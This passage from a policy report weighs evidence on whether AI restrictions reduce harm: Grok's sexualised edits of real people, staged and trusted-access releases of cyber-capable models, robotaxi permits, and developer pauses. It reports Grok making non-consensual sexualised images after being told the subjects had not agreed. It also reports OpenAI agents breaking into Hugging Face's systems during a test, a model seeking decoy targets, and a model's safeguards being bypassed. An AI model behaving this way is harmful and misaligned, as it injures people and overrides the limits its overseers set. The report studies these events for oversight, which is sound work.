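| Grok's image editing on X, 2026 | Sexualised pictures of real people | Two snapshots, no comparison group | Yes on X's public pages, cause uncertain |
| Civitai's ban on AI models of real people, 2025 | Sexual deepfakes | Bare counts of models | Unknown |
| Replika's removal of erotic role play, 2023 | Risks to children | None (before-and-after data on users' distress) | Unknown |
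| Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for under-18s, 2025 | Harm to minors | None | Unknown |
| Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written answers, 2022 | Wrong answers | None (a comparison-group study of ChatGPT's release) | Unknown |
| School and university bans | Cheating and weaker learning | None with a comparison group | Unknown |

### Counting Grok's pictures

In late December 2025 X let users edit any picture on the site with Grok in one click. Many asked it to undress women in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. X limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers on 9 January, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), though The New York Times gives 8 January. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok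 From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this restriction applied to subscribers too.

The most widely quoted figures come from before these restrictions. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (The New York Times, 2026), Conger, Freedman and Thompson used data from an analytics company to count the images that Grok's account posted. They found 311,762 in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on that date. They estimated that at least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that 65%, or three million, were sexualised in the 11 days to 8 January, but it also counts images of men and children, and of anyone in swimwear. Neither count continues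 past 8 January, so they provide a baseline but cannot show whether the restrictions reduced the number of such images.

The non-profit AI Forensics has published figures from before and after the restriction. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found that 53% of 20,000 images Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that the share was below 10% by 13–14 January.

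The second snapshot dates from the day before the block on editing real people, so the block can't explain most of the fall unless X switched it on before announcing it. The paywall is a likelier cause. Verified users, who are mostly subscribers, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If no one had subscribed to regain access and subscribers had kept making images at the same rate, the paywall alone would have cut the number of images by 78%.

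The paywall could also have lowered the sexualised share. Suppose Grok posted 100 images before the paywall, 53 of them sexualised, and subscribers requested 22 of the 100, including only two of the sexualised ones. Once only subscribers could make images, the share would be 2 ÷ 22, or 9%, without any new filter. If 53% of subscribers' images had also been sexualised, the paywall alone would not have changed the share, and the fall must have come from a filter or from changes in what people asked for. Separate figures for subscribers from the first snapshot would help to settle this.

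People may also have lost interest or been scared off. The number of images had risen fourteenfold within days, and such crazes can fade as quickly as they start. Musk warned on 3 January that users who made illegal content would face consequences. On 12 January the British media regulator opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. A longer series of daily counts would show whether requests were already falling before 9 January.

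xAI's own estimate is lower. Mediafax's *Scandal internațional în jurul AI-lui lui Elon Musk*, a Romanian article that draws on Politico, says the company reported cutting the volume of these images by about 50%. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, called that a significant reduction that still left a great many images. The article doesn't explain how the company arrived at the figure or whether it covers only X. If it covers every Grok product, it could be consistent with the much larger fall that AI Forensics found on X.

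### Harm that nobody reports

Outsiders could count Grok's images on X because they were public. Conger and colleagues note that the restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, where people could still generate sexual content in private.

In Reuters tests reprinted by NDTV as *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*, nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person had not agreed. Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January and for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. With so few prompts, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical prompts, which is good evidence that Grok's safeguards were weaker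 than theirs. Reuters ran no tests before 14 January, so its results do not show whether Grok's safeguards had improved.

Complaints are an even less reliable measure of private harm, since the person in a picture may never learn that it exists. Publicity about a restriction can also make victims more likely to complain. If 1,000 people a month are victims and 5% complain, there are 50 complaints. If a restriction then halves the number of victims but news coverage raises the reporting rate to 12%, complaints rise to 60 and the restriction appears to have failed.

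Counting images avoids this problem but doesn't give the number of victims. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not analyse the prompts or original photographs, so it cannot say how many people consented or whether the original photographs were already sexualised.

Counts of images of children vary even more. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 and extrapolated to about 23,000. Bouchaud, checking by hand in a sample of the same size from a slightly earlier period, found 30 images of young people in minimal attire. *Despite pledges from Musk, child sexual abuse material persists on X*, in the Indian Express, describes a later review in which the Canadian Center for Child Protection found 65 instances from before X halted the account. That figure comes from spot checks and doesn't estimate the total, because X restricts access to its data.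 These counts used different methods, so the differences between them don't measure change over time. To measure that, the same team would have to apply the same definition and search equally hard before and after a restriction.

### Harm that moves elsewhere

*Displacement* is a form of leakage in which the harmful activity moves to another product or website. After 9 January, people who didn't want to pay could turn to Grok's separate app, which remained free. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok outside X and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* indicates that the problem lasted. Neither finding proves displacement, since people may have been making just as many of these images outside X before the restriction. Proving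 it would require counting the images made there before and after the restriction.

Harm may have fallen even if people made as many images as before. About 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok's account were replies to other posts, so a woman could find an altered picture directly beneath her own photograph. Someone who makes the same picture in a private app can still circulate it, but fewer people are likely to see it. Counting only the images made would miss this difference.

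Displacement is a bigger problem when people can download the model. Civitai is a website where users share AI image models, including small add-on files that adapt a larger model to produce one person's likeness. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 33,804 of the 221,304 items it surveyed on the site (15%) were adapted to imitate real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) gives a similar total for models labelled "celebrity", and 97 of the 100 most downloaded of these depicted identifiable women.

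Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned content depicting real people in May 2025. In a headline that month, listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual AI pornography. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* cites a later 404 Media investigation suggesting that users moved about 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing site.

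That is about 15% of the earlier total, but it doesn't show how much of the harm continued after the ban. Everyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it, and users may have moved others to sites that nobody searched. The most popular models may have been the most likely to be moved. If the 5,000 models that moved had attracted 60% of downloads and half of their users followed them, 30% of the earlier use would continue, twice what the file count implies. But some of the copies may have attracted no users at all. The published figures only count files, and no one seems to have counted the deepfakes that people made with the models before and after the ban.

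### Harm that the restriction causes

Replika is an app with an AI companion that many users treat as a friend or partner. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's owner to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role play worldwide, and the companion began answering sexual messages with "let's change the subject". According to De Freitas and colleagues' *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), about half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companion.

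De Freitas and colleagues treated the removal as a natural experiment. They tested whether users felt that their companion had become someone else, and whether this led to mourning and worse mental health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a comparison of Reddit posts by Replika users before and after the removal with posts about OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but Replika's provoked more sadness, more language suggesting poor mental health and more descriptions of total loss. In both groups, people who called the chatbot a partner were more likely to write this way.

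Comparing two unpopular updates shows how much worse one was than the other, but not how users would have felt without the update. A better comparison group would be users of another companion app that did not change during those weeks. The people who post on Reddit after an update are also likely to be the most upset. If satisfied users stay silent, the share of sad posts can jump from 5% to 50% even when only a small minority of users are unhappy.

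In a separate study, the same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion. Users expected to mourn it more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, but less than a beloved pet. These were predictions, but they support the idea that the distress reported on Reddit was more than annoyance at losing a paid feature.

Distress of this kind should count as a loss, even if the restriction achieved its purpose. In Replika's case, the people distressed were adults, while the authority was concerned about children. None of these studies measures whether children saw less sexual content, so we can't tell whether any benefit to them outweighed the distress.

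In November 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, ended open-ended chat for people under 18. Supporters expected the change to protect minors from unhealthy attachment and harmful conversations. The Replika findings suggest that it could also have distressed minors who were already attached to a character, although those findings come from a different app with mostly adult users. No published study seems to have measured either effect.

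The age limit allows a *regression discontinuity* study, which would compare people who had just turned 18 when the rule began, and kept their access, with people a few months younger, who lost it. The two groups are otherwise very similar, so a later difference in their wellbeing would probably be an effect of the rule. However, 17-year-olds can claim to be 18 or switch to another app, which would shrink the measured difference.

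Such a study would also need many users. Suppose 2% of young users a year need treatment for self-harm, and losing open-ended chat would cut that to 1.5%. The study would need about 11,000 people on each side of the age limit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half of the younger group got round the rule, the difference would halve and the study would need about 47,000 on each side. Surveys of mood or sleep would need fewer people, because every respondent gives a score. Character.AI could identify both groups from its account records, but outside researchers can't.

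### Bans on AI-written answers and schoolwork

The programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers in early December 2022 because too many were wrong. The best-designed study of the site in this period, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimates the effect of ChatGPT's release. It uses difference-in-differences to compare weekly posts on Stack Overflow with those on four similar platforms that ChatGPT affected less, and checks 100 weeks of earlier data to see whether posting had followed similar trends.

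The study counts the weeks from 27 November 2022 as the period after ChatGPT's release. The ban began almost at the start of that period, so the estimate combines the effects of ChatGPT and the ban. If moderators deleted AI-written answers and the data exclude them, the study would overstate how much ChatGPT itself reduced posting.

The number of posts is also the wrong outcome for judging the ban, because the site wanted fewer wrong answers and post counts do not measure accuracy. A study of the ban would need to compare the accuracy of answers on Stack Overflow with that of answers on similar sites that allowed AI-written answers, before and after December 2022.

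Schools and universities have also restricted generative AI, but no published study seems to compare those that banned it with similar ones that did not. The learning losses in the Turkish school experiment give schools a reason to consider restrictions, but a school can usually block a chatbot only on its own network and devices, so pupils could still use it at home. A ban might therefore reduce learning in class, where a teacher could have supervised chatbot use, and leave homework unchanged. Comparing exam results before and after the bans with those of neighbouring schools would show whether pupils learned more. Teachers' reports of cheating would be less useful because a ban may make teachers look harder for it.

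### What a credible estimate needs

**A baseline rate** comes first, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal in the Grok case. If the account posted 100,000 images a day after the paywall, that would be 80% below the surge in early January but nearly three times the rate in the days before it. The surge is the better baseline for estimating the paywall's effect, because one-click editing would have stayed free without the paywall. The earlier rate is closer to what would have happened if X had never introduced the feature. Neither rate alone is a good forecast of how many images people would have made in February.

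A comparison platform helps with that forecast if it faces the same demand, keeps its rules unchanged and attracts few users from the restricted platform. If ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama also refused such requests before January, they would not work as comparisons for Grok, because their counts would be zero in both periods. Other tools for undressing people in photographs face similar demand, but any Grok users who moved to them would make the harm averted look larger than it was.

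Suppose a site posts 1,000 abusive images a day before a restriction and 200 afterwards, while a smaller, unaffected site goes from 500 to 300. If demand fell by the same 40% everywhere, the restricted site would have had 600 images a day without the restriction, so the restriction removed 400 a day, not 800. If 150 a day moved to the developer's private app, the net reduction is 250. Ordinary difference-in-differences instead assumes that, without the restriction, both sites would have fallen by the same 200 images a day. It gives a reduction of 600, or 450 after displacement. The two answers differ because the sites started at different levels. Researchers should use the earlier trends to decide which assumption is more reasonable before they see the result.

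An outside count matters because a developer that wants to avoid further regulation has a reason to report a large fall in harm. Canada may get something close to an outside count. In June 2026 its privacy commissioner published findings against X and xAI and recommended that they suspend image generation until they could show that their safeguards worked. According to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, xAI refused but agreed to provide quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence of how well the safeguards work. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada says the companies had already added safeguards during the investigation, so audits that begin now will miss the earliest changes. The baseline for images made privately in the app and on the website would have to come from xAI's logs from before January, if the company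 kept them and lets the auditors check them.

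## Staged release and trusted access

Under staged release and trusted access, developers choose who gets a system first. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected organisations early access to their strongest cybersecurity functions, so that defenders could fix software before attackers had equally good tools. Anthropic's programme found flaws much faster than anyone fixed them. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to open-source projects. No published study seems to have estimated how many attacks either company's programme prevented.

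### From limited to wider release

A staged release has four steps:

1. The developer gives the system to a small group, or gives everyone a weaker version.
2. The developer and outside researchers watch for faults and misuse.
3. The developer repairs the model or its filters, or the early users repair weaknesses in their own products.
4. The developer widens access if the evidence supports it, and the cycle can start again.

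Trusted access may stay at the first step for good, much as some medicines are available only to enrolled patients. Either measure prevents harm only under certain conditions:

- **The early users reveal the faults that matter.** Vetted organisations rarely commit fraud, so their ordinary use is a poor guide to what criminals will try.
- **The restriction holds.** *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* is a 2023 survey of release methods. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recalls that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on a hosted service, and that the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) leaked 12 days later.
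- **Repairs finish in time**, before the wider release and before attackers find a substitute.
- **The developer is willing to wait.** If the release date is fixed, the observation step can't change it.
- **The repairs would not have happened anyway.**

Suppose early users reveal 60% of the dangerous faults, the developer repairs half of those in time, and 80% of attackers have no substitute. Staging then averts only 24% of the harm (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8), although none of the three figures looks low on its own.

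*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that outside auditors may fear losing their early access if they publish unflattering results. It suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, which would also widen the range of uses people try before the general release.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 and released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, the company feared that people would use the larger versions for fake news, impersonation by email and abusive posts on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

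Meanwhile, partners at four universities and institutes studied the models. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated text. The average score rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 and then 6.91 for the two larger versions, which suggests that the last increase in size added little. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extra training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for extremist ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. These results describe what a propagandist could do with GPT-2 but do not measure how many people misused it.

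OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far" and gave this as one reason to publish the two largest versions of GPT-2. This doesn't show that staging prevented misuse. OpenAI made the observation while the smaller versions were public, so withholding the larger ones prevented misuse only if people would have misused them. GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest propagandists, who could hire writers instead. Misuse may also have gone unseen. If five groups had used GPT-2 for propaganda and monitors had an independent 10% chance of spotting each, the chance of spotting none would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

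No other company released a similar model all at once in the same months that could have served as a comparison. The partners' studies also don't measure what staging kept outside researchers from doing with the full model during those nine months.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it did not plan a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model would instead be available to launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could secure their systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 more organisations joined in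 June, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. This is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the increase may have come from Mozilla searching harder the second time.

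Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself, and it publishes a dashboard that tracks each flaw from discovery to repair (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's figures for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
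| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

The 12% understates the eventual success rate because many of the reports were recent. The May batch gives a better idea. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of that batch in more than five months. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. The May batch may also have been smaller than it looked, because Anthropic has since removed duplicate reports from its totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

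Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it is too low because it leaves out the slower repairs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that some serious flaws are still undisclosed more than 90 days after Anthropic reported them.

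Human labour is the main constraint. Security firms have to check each finding, and maintainers, often volunteers, have to write and test the patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but this rate includes flaws that had already been reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. In May the firms agreed with the model's rating of high or critical in only 62% of cases. A newer free service, OSS Scanner, sends findings to maintainers without human review. Of 34 such reports published by the project behind curl, a widely used program, the maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

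VulnCheck, a security company, calls the programme's record on fixes "a staggering failure". It compares the 217 fixes marked in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings with all 37,966 possible flaws. This is too harsh, because nobody has yet checked most of those candidates and the dashboard gives a higher number of patches for the same date. Schneier (2026), a security expert, objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, that Anthropic has not released enough detail for others to check its claims. The ledger partly addresses this objection because it holds a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later confirm that Anthropic did not change the details. They still can't judge a flaw's importance until the details are public.

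The partners' own repairs are harder to count. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey that only 33 organisations answered, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, which also reports more than 9,300 patches for about 135,000 flaws, including those Anthropic found itself. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* notes that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so the 7% patch rate these figures imply is a minimum. If the partners that disclosed their patches had found a third of the flaws, they would have patched about a fifth of the flaws they found.

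### Flaws found, repairs caused and attacks prevented

The dashboard counts any patch made after Anthropic reports a flaw, including one that the maintainer was already writing, so some of the patches may not be an effect of trusted access. Defenders could also have used public models. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, although they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. The effect of Glasswing is the number of repairs beyond those that defenders would have made with public models, and no one has published that number.

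There is even less evidence on attacks. VulnCheck has linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but a successful head start would also produce a low number. Todd cites VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, in which attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI (1.3%), roughly the rate for flaws in general. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about six of the 442. The difference could be due to chance, and attackers may yet exploit flaws that became public only recently.

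Anthropic could have learned more by choosing at random which open-source projects to scan first and using the later ones as a comparison group. Attacks would still be hard to study because they are so rare. If early scanning halved the share of flaws that are exploited, from 1.3% to 0.65%, researchers would need about 3,600 flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is more flaws in total than Anthropic has reported. Measuring the number of days until a patch would require a far smaller sample.

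The company has since widened access in two ways. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that customers could use the newer Mythos 5 through tools that return only a list of flaws, a suggested patch or an alert. Users can't ask the model to write an attack. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older programme for vetted professionals and created three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on systems, and Specialized Access covers tests of power grids, flight systems and other critical infrastructure.

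Todd reports a test of these tiers on simulated attacks. Anthropic's filters stopped the public model at the first prompt every time, and stopped the Defense Access version in 46 of 50 trials. They never stopped the Red Team version, which completed 34 of 50 attacks, the same success rate as a model without safeguards. The filters therefore separated the tiers as intended in this test. This protection depends on keeping attackers out of the higher tiers, so vetting applicants matters as much as the filters.

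### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the US government had asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners, whose names the company shared with officials. Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch* (2026), citing a report in The Information, says the government would approve customers one by one. The technology writer Andrew O'Malley reports that officials cleared the general release 12 days after the preview began. OpenAI published the safety report for that release, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on 9 July.

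OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still finish their work. Approved partners can test the second reasonably well. For the first, OpenAI relied on people and programs that deliberately attacked the safeguards, and it had used over 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks before the preview. The 13 days would have prevented harm only if the preview led to repairs that the earlier testing had not. A dated list of the faults partners found and the changes OpenAI made in response would help outsiders judge whether it did.

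Any harm from the delay is also unmeasured. OpenAI objected that the process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners", but users still had GPT-5.5. The preview's dates are public, but not the date OpenAI would otherwise have released the models. OpenAI had planned some testing with partners anyway, so the government's request may have delayed the release by less than 13 days.

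OpenAI combined staged release with trusted access for GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), this rating means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, received Astra first, from 3 September, and paying customers were to follow within days.

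The public version of OpenAI's Astra model reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI gave full cyber functions to a small group of testers that included the US government and operators of critical infrastructure. Fortune reports that OpenAI declined to name the companies and would widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". OpenAI has not defined that phrase with a number, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would lead it to widen access.

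These restrictions can also hinder defenders, because demonstrating an attack is a common way to prove that a flaw is real. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across leading models before OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 in August. Trusted access reduces this problem for organisations that pass the vetting, but a small firm that doesn't apply, or is still waiting for an answer, remains subject to the stricter filters.

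### The head start

A *head start* is the time between defenders' first access to a capability and its general availability. For Mythos Preview, its length depends on which release counts as general availability. Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with stricter filters, 63 days after announcing Glasswing. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol on general release 93 days after the announcement, and reported that it was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks. The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had 37 days before Sol's release. Some launch partners had a longer head start because they had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

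Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* mentions that the Chinese company 360 had already claimed a tool equal to Mythos. However, 360 was describing its own product, and a benchmark score only partly measures what Sol can do. OpenAI also says Sol is better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks.

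Closed models such as Sol come with filters and monitoring, but people can run an open-weight model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. Defenders' head start against a determined attacker therefore lasts until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute has put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Counted from 7 April, the head start would end between early August and early November. By 2 November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

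These estimates are averages for past models, most of which the public could use as soon as they came out. Restricting access might lengthen the lag, since developers need access to a model to train an imitation on its answers. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges. If such imitation has shortened the lag for past models, withholding Mythos gained more time than the averages suggest, but nobody has measured how much more.

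Whether the time is enough depends on the slowest step in the repair. Suppose a defender finds a flaw 20 days after gaining access. Checking and reporting it takes 30 days, writing the patch takes 45, and most users need another 60 to install it. The patch comes out on day 95, and most users have installed it by day 155.

| When attackers get an equal model | Patch available? | Days until most users are safe |
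|---|---|---|
| Day 93 | No, two days too early | 62 |
| Day 120 (four months) | Yes, but many have not installed it | 35 |
| Day 210 (seven months) | Yes | None, with 55 days to spare |

Trusted access still helps in the first two cases, because without it the defender would have started the same 155 days only when attackers got their model. A shorter patching time would help as much as a longer window. Releasing a patch also creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Installation is therefore urgent even if no attacker has a strong model.

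A large volume of reports makes the problem worse. Suppose a project receives 400 reports and can fix ten a week. In 17 weeks it fixes 170, or 43%. If it fixes them in random order, it removes 43% of the risk on average. If 100 of the flaws account for 80% of the risk and the project fixes those first, it removes about 85%. The low share of flaws patched in Glasswing therefore doesn't show how much risk remains. That depends on whether maintainers fixed the most dangerous ones, and the published totals don't include that information.

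From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same ones. Help Net Security notes that flaws in critical infrastructure, where fixes are slow to install, will get individual timetables. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the same reason for widening access to defenders. The shorter deadline may lead maintainers to fix flaws sooner, but it also exposes users to attack when maintainers can't meet it.

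### When each model is only slightly better

Sceptics of staged release argue that most new models are only slightly better than models anyone can already use, so withholding one denies attackers little. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time with the best public model and 11% with the new one. For every 1,000 attempts during the delay, staging would prevent ten successful attacks. If the new model raised the rate to 30%, staging would prevent 200. Sceptics also argue that a developer that tests thoroughly before release and monitors users afterwards has little to learn from a limited release.

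A small gain also means that users lose little by waiting, so the argument weakens the case against staging as well as the case for it. The choice depends on whether attackers gain more than ordinary users, which average scores can hide. Mozilla's tenfold increase came from one new model, and an attacker may need only one missing step to turn several minor flaws into a break-in.

The argument also assumes that developers know how large the gain is before release. Testing can miss things, as Amazon's researchers showed when they got round Fable 5's safeguards within days. A limited release is most useful when the developer's own tests are least reliable. It matters more for open weights than for a hosted service, because a developer can hardly withdraw open weights. These points don't justify staging every release. A developer could publish in advance how large a gain, and on which tests,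 would trigger a staged release, and outsiders could then check whether it had staged the models that needed it.

### Robotaxis: permits in steps and crashes per mile

Driverless taxis have a better record to study, because regulators expand their permits in stages and crashes can be counted per mile. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a safety driver, another to test without one and a third to deploy. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Federal rules have required companies to report crashes since 2021.

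Regulators can also withdraw the permits, as they did with Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 10 August 2023 the Commission let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after several crashes, the Department asked Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about six metres. The Department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later, and General Motors ended funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

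Waymo kept expanding, and its figures for 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 put the rate of crashes with serious injuries about 90% below that of human drivers in the same areas. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found a rate about 85% lower. These figures are far better evidence on harm than any count of misused prompts, because the number of miles is known, companies are legally required to report crashes, and the human crash rate gives an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

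The benchmark, however, estimates how safe Waymo's cars are compared with human drivers, not the effect of staging. Measuring that effect would require comparing Waymo's record with the one it would have had if it had expanded all at once, and no similar company did that. Comparing Waymo's earlier and later stages doesn't isolate the effect either, because its software improved while its permits widened, and companies usually begin in places and conditions that suit their cars. The permits may have prevented crashes by keeping immature cars off difficult roads, or Waymo may have been careful enough to expand at the same pace without them. Cruise went through the same permit system and had a very different outcome, which suggests that the company matters at least as much as the permit stages.

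To isolate the effect of slower expansion on crashes, regulators would have to let robotaxi companies expand faster in some cities than in similar ones, with the faster cities ideally chosen at random. They would also have to count crashes by all drivers in both groups, because slower expansion leaves more trips to humans. Suppose people have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 0.02. If a delay leaves 10 million robotaxi miles to human drivers, it adds 1.8 serious crashes. The delay would then reduce crashes overall only if it also led the company to repair a fault that would have caused more than 1.8.

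## Pauses chosen by developers, and how rivals responded

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some of their own training and releases without a regulator's order. Both have described their reasons and some of the repairs they made. No published study estimates the benefits or drawbacks of the pauses. The evidence that rivals gained is mostly a rise in Google's share of spending on one platform, and the most quoted figure covers a single Sunday.

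### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, and let each type of work resume once it met new security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

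These were development pauses, and customers kept the models they already had. OpenAI also paused deployment by delaying the release of GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that the release date was unclear anyway (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems from the internet and to extend automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its strongest models use tools. Staff are expected to stop the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. If that work takes up half of a company's computing power, total use rises by about 10%, and the increase continues after the pause ends.

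Astra behaved better in tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also planted decoy targets in the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of trials and Astra in none.

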